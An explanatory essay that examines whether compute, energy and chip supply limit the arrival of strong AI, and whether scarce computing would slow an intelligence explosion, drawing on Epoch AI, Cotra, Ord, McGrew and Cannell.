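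The figures so far are for running a strong AI. The simplest estimate for training one counts the computation a brain does while a person grows up and learns a profession. This takes about thirty years, or 10⁹ seconds. The total is 10²⁴ FLOP if the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and 10³⁰ FLOP if it runs at 10²¹ FLOP/s.

As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's model Grok 4. That is 500 times the first total and above the lifetime total for any speed in Carlsmith's range, but only 1/2,000 of the second total. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, developers would close that gap in a little under five years. So even Dettmers's estimate, taken at face value, suggests a delay of some years rather than a barrier.

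The lifetime calculation may underestimate the computing needed, because machines usually learn much less from each experience than people do. Carlsmith mentions AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself 4.9 million times. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. Children also start with brains shaped by evolution, and the calculation leaves out whatever that contributes to their learning.

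Grok 4 is evidence against the lower estimate. If 10²⁴ FLOP were enough to train a strong AI with today's methods, Grok 4's training run, which used 500 times as much, should have produced one. It didn't, so either the brain does more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or today's training methods use compute much less effectively than a child does. Both would raise the amount of compute developers need, but the second leaves more room for better methods to reduce it.

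### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used such comparisons in 2020 to forecast when people could train "transformative AI". Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, defines this as AI powerful enough to cause a qualitatively different future. Her method treats compute as a key bottleneck, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, so the forecast depends on when enough FLOP will be affordable.

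Cotra worked from six "biological anchors", each a different guess at the training compute required. One starts from the lifetime calculation. Another adds up everything that the nervous systems of our ancestors computed over the whole of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. A third takes the information in human DNA as a guide to the number of parameters. The remaining three got most of the weight. They imagine a neural network that needs about as much compute to run as a brain, and use machine-learning trends to estimate how much training it would take. In simplified form,

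C = F × H × D

where F is the compute needed for each second of running, D is the number of attempts the system must learn from, and H is the length of each attempt in seconds. Cotra called H the horizon length. A model that learns to predict the next word finds out at once whether it was right, so H is tiny. A model that learned to run a company by trial and error might wait years for each result. Since H multiplies everything else, a horizon a thousand times longer means a thousand times more compute. Cotra's short, medium and long horizons gave central estimates of roughly 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶ FLOP. She also kept back 10 percent of her probability in case every anchor was too low.

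These totals are far higher than the lifetime figure of 10²⁴, although both start from similar estimates of the brain's computing power. Most of the disagreement about training is therefore about how efficiently machines learn, and better neuroscience would not resolve it. Cotra added assumptions about chip prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency, and estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by the early 2050s.

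Critics such as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that brains are a poor guide to machines, because the two may use compute in completely different ways. A brain, unlike a data centre, has to run on 20 watts and fit through the birth canal. Image recognition suggests that an estimate based on the brain can be much too high for a particular skill. If the visual cortex does 1 percent of the brain's work, at 10¹³ FLOP/s, a lifetime of seeing takes 10²² FLOP. Training ResNet-152, a well-known image classifier, took about 10¹⁹ FLOP according to Carlsmith, a thousand times less, though the classifier does only a small part of what human vision does.

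Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the biological anchors method. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defends it as a way of setting rough limits on when strong AI will arrive. That is a sensible use, though limits that run from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP exclude very little. The objection that brains are a poor guide to what machines need is a bigger problem for the hardware argument. If it is right, no estimate of the brain's compute, however high, can show that strong AI is out of reach.

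Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a reading of an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, looks back at the forecast. Alexander gives Cotra a lot of credit for predicting the AI boom and recognising how much scale would matter, but he thinks her date was much too late because she assumed algorithms would improve more slowly than they have. She had relied on the only study of algorithmic progress then available. He thinks her other inputs were more or less right.

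Transformative AI had not arrived when Alexander wrote, so he judges the forecast date by the pace of progress since 2020. A single wrong input may also be too simple an explanation. When Cotra moved her own median about ten years earlier in 2022, she gave around five reasons, and none of them was simply that algorithms were improving faster than she had assumed. Evidently, different reasonable choices within the same model could have produced quite different dates from the start.

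Algorithmic progress matters just as much for the sceptics' threshold. Suppose that strong AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP with today's methods, and that better methods halve the requirement every year. After ten years, strong AI would take about 10²⁷ FLOP, only twice what Grok 4 used. The halving time is uncertain, though, and progress could stall.

### What conventional chips have done so far

The performance of actual systems is better evidence than any comparison with brains. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons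 of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said that measurements beyond 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks.

In 2020, Carlsmith gave examples of tasks the brain can perform, including reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code to solve it within an hour. On METR's tasks, the best models now usually succeed at those of that length and at considerably longer ones. However, most of METR's tasks involve software, so the result may not carry over to work such as nursing management or diplomacy.

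The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader because it combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5 at 150, and its *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) puts OpenAI's newest flagship at 167. AI has kept improving on conventional chips, but no score on the index marks where strong AI begins.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent. Six months later, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models and so gives the score to use when comparing them. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent in a set-up that used OpenAI's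 features for managing what the model keeps in view as it plays. The difference shows how much the software around a model can add without changing the model. The foundation does not claim that these results make Astra an AGI.

The same generation of systems still fails at a lot of work that competent people can do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

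Failures of this kind would disqualify a system under the strict definition Dettmers used in his LessWrong comments, where he counted a system as AGI only if it avoids silly mistakes that a competent person would not make. He added that if a system only had to solve problems better than people on average, his forecast would be close to that of a colleague who did expect AGI. His claim that AGI is physically impossible therefore depends heavily on the reliability requirement, but his arguments about heat and density do not explain why reliability should need so much more compute.

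The companies have not published training figures for their closed 2026 models, so outsiders do not know how much compute the recent progress took. If the largest training run had grown fivefold in the year after Grok 4, the best systems of 2026 would have reached these results with at most about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 1/400 of a lifetime's computation at Dettmers's 10²¹ FLOP/s. Reliable judgement over months of work could still need far more compute than everything achieved so far. Evidence for that would have to come from tasks at which AI keeps failing as developers add compute, and the METR and ARC-AGI-3 results show that some failures that seemed persistent have disappeared within months.

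## How much more computing can be built

A high estimate of the compute strong AI needs supports the hardware argument only if nobody can supply that much. Three limits could restrict the supply. The laws of physics set a minimum energy for each calculation. Conventional chips have a higher minimum, which engineers can approach but cannot beat without switching to another kind of machine. Industry can build only as many chips as it can power, manufacture and pay for. For the same electricity, physics would allow tens of thousands of times more computing than an H100 provides, and the best possible conventional chip would allow perhaps two hundred times more. The industrial limit is harder to state as one number because it changes every year.

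### From the Landauer limit to the best possible chip

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second and draws 700 watts, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is about 240 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit at room temperature. But an operation on decimal numbers passes through many logic gates and erases many bits. If it erases between 1,000 and 10,000 bits, the H100 uses between 24,000 and 240,000 times the limit for those erasures.

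Ordinary transistors cannot get that close. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient a chip could become with CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. They add up the energy lost in transistors and the energy lost in the wires between them:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

E is the energy for one 4-bit operation, N is the number of transistors that switch during it, and Q is the energy lost at each switch. For the wires, C is the capacitance per metre (the charge a metre of wire stores per volt), L is the length of wire that each switch must charge, and V is the supply voltage.

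Each quantity has a lower limit. A transistor with an energy barrier only as high as the Landauer limit would be too unreliable to store a bit, so Ho and colleagues set Q at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules or more. A minimal circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at a time, so N is at least 30, and the control circuits of a real chip could raise it to 3,000. Capacitance per metre has barely changed since 2007, but Ho and colleagues optimistically assume it could fall tenfold. Voltage could in theory fall from about 0.7 volts to 0.036. But at that voltage a transistor would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved, so they set the minimum at 0.1 volts.

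Drawing values at random from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues assume that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, which puts the ceiling at about 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so a ceiling of anywhere from about 40 to 1,000 times is plausible. Their printed range for the wires seems to use the voltage without squaring it. If their simulation did the same, correcting it would raise the ceiling two- or threefold, which is well within the uncertainty.

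NVIDIA's newer B200 performs about 2 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule at its peak, about 1/235 of the ceiling. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.4 years, the pace Pilz and colleagues found, chips will close the 207-fold gap about 18 years after the H100's release, around 2040. At the same pace, they would close a 40-fold gap in about 2035 and a 1,000-fold gap in about 2046.

The estimate covers only digital chips that separate memory from calculation, connect them with ordinary wires and erase information as they run. Machines that differ in any of these ways could do better. But the estimate is generous for the chips it covers, because it includes the energy used by wires inside the arithmetic circuit and omits the energy needed to fetch data from memory. Ho and colleagues list about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules for fetching one bit from a chip's main memory and 0.15 × 10⁻¹² joules for a 16-bit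 operation. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as roughly 500 operations on it. This supports Dettmers's emphasis on memory, and it means only a workload that uses each number many times could get near the ceiling.

An efficiency limit caps the size of a training run only if power and time are also fixed. Suppose a 5-gigawatt site ran for 300 days with chips at Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit. If the chips received 700 of every 1,700 watts, as in an H100 installation, and achieved 40 percent utilisation, the site would perform about 6 × 10³⁰ 16-bit operations, roughly 12,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. That would cover both Cotra's short-horizon estimate of 10³⁰ FLOP and the computation a human brain performs in thirty years, by Dettmers's estimate. Cotra's medium-horizon estimate of 10³³ FLOP would take about 160 such sites drawing 800 gigawatts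 in total, far more than the United States generates on average. So if strong AI needs 10³³ FLOP or more and training methods do not improve, the sceptics are right that conventional hardware falls short.

### Epoch's forecast for 2030

Industry will run into its own limits long before 2040. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. That pace would lead to training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times what GPT-4 probably used. Epoch estimated the largest run that each of several constraints would allow.

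| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US regions | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in computation and communication | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was probably feasible and that power would run short first, followed by chips. Delays also limit training, because each step has to finish before the next can start, so extra chips help only by processing more text per step. Developers do not know how much text a step can process before adding more stops helping. The distance between data centres matters little. Epoch considered data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, where exchanging results after each step would take 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run could still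 fit in 240 million steps. At GPT-4's rumoured 60 million tokens per step, that would be enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The forecast held up well through July 2025. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training, and fourfold annual growth from there gives 5 × 10²⁶ by July 2025. Epoch later estimated the same figure for Grok 4, which was released that month. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ would require 400 times as much compute, which would take a little over four years at the same pace.

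### Electricity

Epoch based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. These needed about 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and training runs to last three times as long, which would spread out the energy use. With these changes, the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

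The largest AI developer might have 8 gigawatts for a single training run by 2030. Epoch AI projected that US data centre capacity would grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by then. Other uses would need 60, leaving 30 for AI. The 8 gigawatts assumes that the developer holds a third of that 30 and devotes 80 percent of its share to one run. The 80 percent looks high, because a later Epoch study found that AI power use was split about equally between training, experiments and inference. If the run used a third of the developer's share instead, it would get a little over 3 gigawatts. A developer can concentrate its machines on one run for a few months, but customers and researchers would then have too little computing.

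Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports in September 2026 that the record power capacity of a single site had doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since September 2024, when xAI's Colossus 1 held it with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Power capacity therefore grew 2.3-fold a year and computing capacity 3.3-fold. Most of the increase in computing came from using more electricity, and about 1.4-fold a year came from getting more computing out of each watt. Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. Getting from there to 6 gigawatts would take about two years at the recent pace.

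In 2024, Epoch estimated that connecting a new power plant to the grid takes about five years and completing a transmission line takes about ten, while a gas or solar plant takes under two years to build. These delays give developers a reason to generate electricity on site or to spread a training run over several regions.

AI companies can also afford the power. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 costing $30,000 uses only about $3,000 of electricity in five years. Epoch estimated that paying for new gas plants, even with carbon capture, would add about 20 percent to the cost of the chips, rising to 40 percent by 2030. The main limits on power are therefore permits, equipment and waiting times, at least below about 100 gigawatts. Epoch thought that going much beyond that would take an unprecedented effort.

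### Chips and memory

An AI chip consists of a processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which a factory joins in a step called advanced packaging. In 2024, Epoch AI found that packaging and memory limited production more than processors did, since the two million H100s expected that year needed only about 5 percent of the relevant processor capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Its *Data Insights* reached the same conclusion about 2025. This kind of shortage is easier to relieve than a shortage of the most advanced factories. TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity during 2024, and makers of ordinary memory can convert their lines to high-bandwidth memory, though this leaves less memory for other buyers.

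Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents by about the start of 2026. Epoch AI says new supply is growing about 2.5-fold a year. The 2024 forecast assumed that one developer could get a fifth of the world's stock, so a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need a stock of about 100 million. If the stock also grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in early 2028, so chip supply is ahead of the forecast.

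Growth has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since then, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect the wait for NVIDIA's next generation of chips. Meanwhile, other suppliers have expanded. Epoch's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65 percent, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful designs.

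Memory has limited growth less than a sceptic might expect. Epoch measures inference capacity with an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. In the year to November 2026, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold on this index, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic. If the memory bottleneck had been getting steadily worse, agent capacity should have grown more slowly than arithmetic. Even so, Epoch estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described demand as outstripping supply in November. Companies cannot buy as much as they want in such a shortage, but supply can still grow very fast.

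Some countries face a much lower limit. Epoch estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, and that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. But the hardware argument holds only if the limit also applies to whoever has the most chips.

### Growth by adding chips

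*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the computing power of the leading systems grew about 2.5-fold a year, because the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold. If chips stopped improving but companies kept adding them at the same rate, growth would fall to 1.6-fold a year.

If chips don't improve, cost and power grow at the same rate as compute. New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion. After five years of 1.6-fold annual growth, the leading site would have about ten times the computing power, cost around $370 billion and draw nearly 12 gigawatts. That would be hard but perhaps possible. After ten years it would cost $3.8 trillion and draw 120 gigawatts, about a quarter of average US electricity output in 2023.

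Better chips delay the problem without removing it. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* quotes a projection by Pilz and colleagues that the leading system in June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, assuming that chips keep improving. The world's stock of AI chips at the start of 2026 would draw over 10 gigawatts, before cooling and other overheads. If its computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and its energy efficiency improves 1.34-fold a year, it will draw about 120 gigawatts in early 2030 and about 420 in early 2032, which is close to average US electricity generation in 2023.

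Individual developers face an earlier limit if their training runs keep growing at the fivefold annual rate that Epoch AI estimates. Some of that growth came from longer runs, but developers have little reason to train for more than a year, because better methods would overtake the run. Without longer runs, a developer whose training compute grows fivefold a year while the world's supply grows 2.5-fold must double its share of the world's chips every year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so one of them might start from about a tenth and would need the entire supply in a little over three years. Well before then, growth in training runs has to slow towards the growth rate of the total supply.

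Spending trends suggest a similar date. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and Epoch estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year. At that pace, an annual rate of $40 billion would reach $640 billion in two years and $2.6 trillion in three.

Whether investors will pay for more compute depends on what the models earn. A participant in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* cites OpenAI's view that better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the next round of compute. But the participant points out that if a task that takes a person twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, an AI that can do it brings in only twice the revenue, and the investment does not pay off if the compute costs more than double. The participant considers this too simple, and it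 probably is, since an agent that can finish a whole project may be worth far more than one that can do half of it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that power, chips, data and investment could sustain growth to the end of the decade, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why it might not happen.

### Ord's case for a slowdown

These figures all measure the supply of compute. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that developers are getting smaller and smaller gains from each addition to it. Until about 2024, developers used most of their compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. They then added reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. They also began letting finished models write long chains of reasoning before answering, which takes more inference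 compute.

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) compares scaling inference with scaling RL training, using charts OpenAI published for its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in RL training raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. The slope for RL is half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so going from 20 to 80 percent by RL alone takes 100 × 100, or 10,000, times the compute. The chart for o3 fits this, since the score rises from 26 to 88 percent as RL compute increases roughly 10,000-fold.

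OpenAI increased pre-training compute about 100-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Based on earlier estimates, Ord estimates that matching a jump like that by scaling inference would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Matching it by scaling RL would take about a million times as much RL compute, because RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference.

RL still looked cheap at first because developers had used so little of it. If r is the ratio of RL compute to pre-training compute, ten times as much RL multiplies the total cost of training by

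(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

The total rises by only 9 percent when r is 0.01, but 5.5-fold when r is 1. Ord reads a chart from xAI as showing that Grok 4 had reached an r of 1 in July 2025, and he thought the other leading developers were not far behind. Another millionfold increase would require a million data centres the size of Grok 4's, or five for every GPU in it, and about five years of the world's electricity. Chips at Ho and colleagues' central limit would reduce this to about nine days of the world's electricity, which is still more than anyone could spare.

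RL's poor returns may come from how little information a model gets from each long task. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord points out that a model may write a million tokens on such a task and then learn only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit. In pre-training, it learns something from every token. He estimates that RL on these tasks yields about a millionth as much information per FLOP as pre-training. How much this matters depends on what the information is about, since one bit about whether a program works may be more useful than many bits about someone's choice of words.

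Ord's conclusion is much weaker than that of some sceptics, who treat the million data centres as proof that AGI before the 2030s is close to impossible. In the discussion thread he says scaling might become "maybe half as big a deal" as before. He expected developers to have one or two more tenfold increases in RL available and predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", so the rapid progress of 2026 does not refute him. He also warns that benchmarks may understate the problem, because RL works best on tasks with answers a computer can check, and benchmarks tend to contain such tasks.

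The factor of a million is very sensitive to the slopes. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, notes that he estimated them from a few points on charts whose horizontal-axis numbers OpenAI had removed. It gives more weight to the objection that better RL methods can make the slope much steeper, and probably have since o1 and o3. It cites experiments in which one RL method had more than twice the slope of another, though they used far less compute than o1 or o3. If better methods doubled the slope on Ord's charts, RL would scale as well as inference, and the factor of a million would become a thousand. A thousandfold increase would still be very expensive, but chips and spending might cover it over several years.

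More systematic evidence is beginning to appear. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The results fit S-shaped curves, on which progress flattens as performance approaches a maximum. The paper also examines how the choice of method affects that maximum and the compute needed to approach it. Ord would expect the curves to flatten, but if developers can raise the maximum by changing the method, the curve for an old method is a poor guide to how the next one will perform. The experiments were also small by industry standards. On H100s at 40 percent utilisation, they would have used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, around a thousandth of the compute in Grok 4's training run.

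Ord's other concern is that companies pay for training once but pay for inference every time someone uses a model. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he asks whether AI agents manage longer tasks only because people spend more on each one. An analysis by Redwood Research reached the opposite conclusion from his. At the task length where each successive frontier model succeeds half the time, the AI's cost relative to a person's for the same work had not risen. Capping spending at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the trend, and the length of task that agents could manage still doubled about every three months.

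Epoch adds that the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. Scoring about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took about 43 million tokens with an OpenAI model from April 2025 and 5 million with one from December 2025. Each token cost more with the newer model, so the total cost fell by less, about threefold in eight months. Epoch very roughly estimates that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that cost $50,000 when an agent could first do it would cost $500 two years later. This trend addresses the worry that high costs will last better than the worry about the frontier, where each new level of ability is still expensive when it first arrives.

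### Better methods

Falling costs of this kind come partly from chips but mostly from algorithmic efficiency, and nobody has established how fast that improves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and other researchers, and a report by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute both addressed the question in December 2025. Estimates range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. The strong AI in the earlier example would take 10³⁰ FLOP with today's methods, 2,000 times as much as Grok 4. With no additional compute, threefold improvement a year would close that gap in about seven years, and sixtyfold in less than two.

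Much of the spread in estimates comes from measuring different things. Some measure catching up, or how much less compute a new model needs to match an old one. Others measure how much further the largest new model gets than it would have with the old methods. Catching up is easier, because the developer of a small model can train it on a large model's answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, so estimates based on benchmark scores may be too high. The level of performance chosen also matters a great deal. Epoch estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

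Improvements from different years also do not always multiply. A trick that helps small models may do nothing for large ones, and a better way of filtering text loses its value once a model needs all the text there is. Direct comparisons give much lower numbers. In the experiments that introduced Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, an updated transformer appears to need about a fifth of the compute of the original design. Those changes had taken about six years, so the gain was only 1.3-fold a year. The comparison leaves out better data, later stages of training and the specialised sub-networks of newer models, so the full improvement must have been larger. It still gives reason to distrust the top of the range, sixtyfold a year, as a forecast for the frontier, since five years at that rate would multiply to a factor of nearly 800 million.

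Algorithmic gains depend partly on more compute. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, so if the largest models stopped growing, it could bring small models up to their level but not beyond it. Some methods help only at large scale, and researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to new ones. A halt in hardware growth would therefore slow algorithmic progress somewhat, though people could still find better uses for the chips they already had.

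Slower growth might still be enough to matter for several years. If chips stopped improving and developers bought 1.6 times as many each year, a threefold annual gain from better methods would bring combined growth to 4.8-fold a year, nearly as fast as raw training compute has grown since 2020. Even if the halt in chips cut the gain from methods to 1.5-fold, combined growth would be 2.4-fold a year, and the 2,000-fold gap would close in a little under nine years. By then the leading site would cost more than $2 trillion, so at this lower rate developers might well run out of money before the gap closed.

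## Whether scarce computing prevents runaway progress

Moderate sceptics accept that strong AI is possible but doubt that it would lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI and reaches superintelligence within months or even days. In a software intelligence explosion, this happens entirely through better methods, using existing chips. The sceptics reply that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If experiments have to wait for compute, a situation called a compute bottleneck, extra researchers achieve little, even if they are AI systems that cost almost nothing to copy.

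### Experiments that wait for chips

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, describes several limits besides the end of Moore's law. One is that algorithms improve most at the beginning. Sorting methods made their largest gains between 1956 and 1959, and later ones have been only slightly better. Another is the supply of new data, because models have already been trained on much of what people have written. Someone with an IQ of 150 who grew up in the rainforest would be very good at identifying plants, the author writes, but would not suddenly discover quantum physics. New knowledge has to come from tests in the real world, which take time however clever the experimenter is. Programs could teach themselves chess and Go without such tests because a computer can simulate those games exactly.

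The point about testing is convincing for medicine or robotics, but most experiments in AI research run on computers. A computer can also check a program or a formal proof, so models can practise on such tasks without new human data. The author called the point about algorithms the weakest after a commenter observed that people learn from far less data than AI does. Another commenter agreed that growth would level off, but expected it to do so far above the human level. The essay has no good answer to that, because a single constraint is enough to end exponential growth eventually but might take effect only after AI had far surpassed people.

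Bob McGrew, who was leading research at OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the factory automation company Arda, makes a more specific argument about chips in a No Priors podcast interview, reported in InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026). He starts from a popular calculation. If AI instantly does a share s of researchers' work, the rest takes 1 − s of the original time, so research goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Automating 50 percent of the work doubles the speed, automating 90 percent makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99 percent makes it a hundred times as fast.

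McGrew calls this reasoning plainly wrong. He says that even in 2024, OpenAI's progress depended less on how many engineers it had than on its GPUs, where they were and how they were connected. He estimates that researchers get about 35 percent of the best possible use out of their GPUs, and that full automation could raise this to 90 percent. He compares this gain of about 2.6 times to the step from GPT-4o to reasoning models such as o3. Going from 90 to 99 percent would add only another tenth, so progress would then flatten until more chips arrived.

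The 35 percent is one former executive's judgement, so the 2.6 is only a rough guide. The gain in speed would happen once, but its benefits would accumulate for as long as the higher speed lasted. Research that went 2.6 times as fast for five years would achieve what used to take 13. The "best possible use" also depends on what researchers know. If someone found that a small experiment reliably predicts the result of one a hundred times larger, researchers could answer far more questions with the same GPUs, and McGrew's 100 percent would no longer be the maximum.

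Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in an interview that everyone in the industry is short of compute and that the amount Google has today reflects decisions he made in 2024, according to Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). But Pichai thinks some scarcity is good for research because it pushes people to find more efficient algorithms.

### Cannell's argument from the brain

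Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes on LessWrong, argues against an even faster scenario in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. "Foom" is a nickname for an explosion in which AI goes from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation in days or hours. Cannell considers it possible but unlikely. In his account, an AI's power cannot exceed the product

(capability per FLOP) × (FLOP per joule) × (joules)

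and a similar product limits it by money. A sudden leap of several orders of magnitude therefore needs a sudden leap in at least one of these factors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that brains use about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires, which would leave a lot of room for better machines. Cannell replies that the brain performs perhaps 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. A machine a million times more efficient would have only 10⁻¹⁹ joules per operation. That is enough for about three switches, by Ho and colleagues' estimate of the minimum energy a reliable transistor needs to switch, but even the simplest circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers needs about 30. Cannell is therefore right that no ordinary chip could be a million times as efficient as a brain, at least if a synaptic operation is equivalent to one such multiplication.

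Cannell wrote the essay partly in response to DaemonicSigil, another LessWrong user, who had answered his earlier claims about efficiency. In it, he claims that the brain is close to the best available trade-off, so an engineer could save energy only by giving up something else, such as size, speed or reliability. He does not think the brain is close to the thermodynamic limit, which only a reversible computer could approach.

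An AI could have far more computing power than any person without being more efficient than a brain, because a data centre can use far more electricity. Amazon's New Carlisle site alone can draw as much as 55 million brains at 20 watts each. Its chips are much less efficient than brains, but their combined peak speed is about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which equals 70,000 brains by Cannell's own conversion of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain.

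Cannell has a better argument about time. An AI that invents a better way of learning still has to train its successor. When he wrote, he estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, which together could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. He estimated that human-level AI takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and assumed that each level beyond it takes ten times more. At the higher figure, training the next level would take all of those GPUs more than a week. Nobody can rent or hack a much larger supercomputer if none exists, and new GPUs take months or years to arrive.

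The numbers have changed, but the argument mostly holds. At 40 percent utilisation, the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed at the start of 2026 could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a day, as much as Grok 4's training run. Grok 4 was not strong AI, so suppose that strong AI takes at least that much and that each further level takes ten times more than the last. Training the next level would then take about ten days on all the world's chips. A developer with a tenth of them would need about three months, and more than two and a half years for the level after that. With a fixed stock of chips and no better methods, self-improvement would slow sharply at every step.

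Better methods could change this. If each new model also found a way to train its successor with a tenth of the compute, the next level would take no longer than the last. Cannell thinks sudden gains of that size are unlikely because evolution and human researchers have searched widely and kept arriving at similar neural networks. He also points to video games, where programmers usually needed only a few years to get the most out of each new generation of hardware. His argument is a good reason to doubt a millionfold improvement in a week, but it doesn't rule out large gains over a year or two. Some improvements, such as the software that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, also need no new training.

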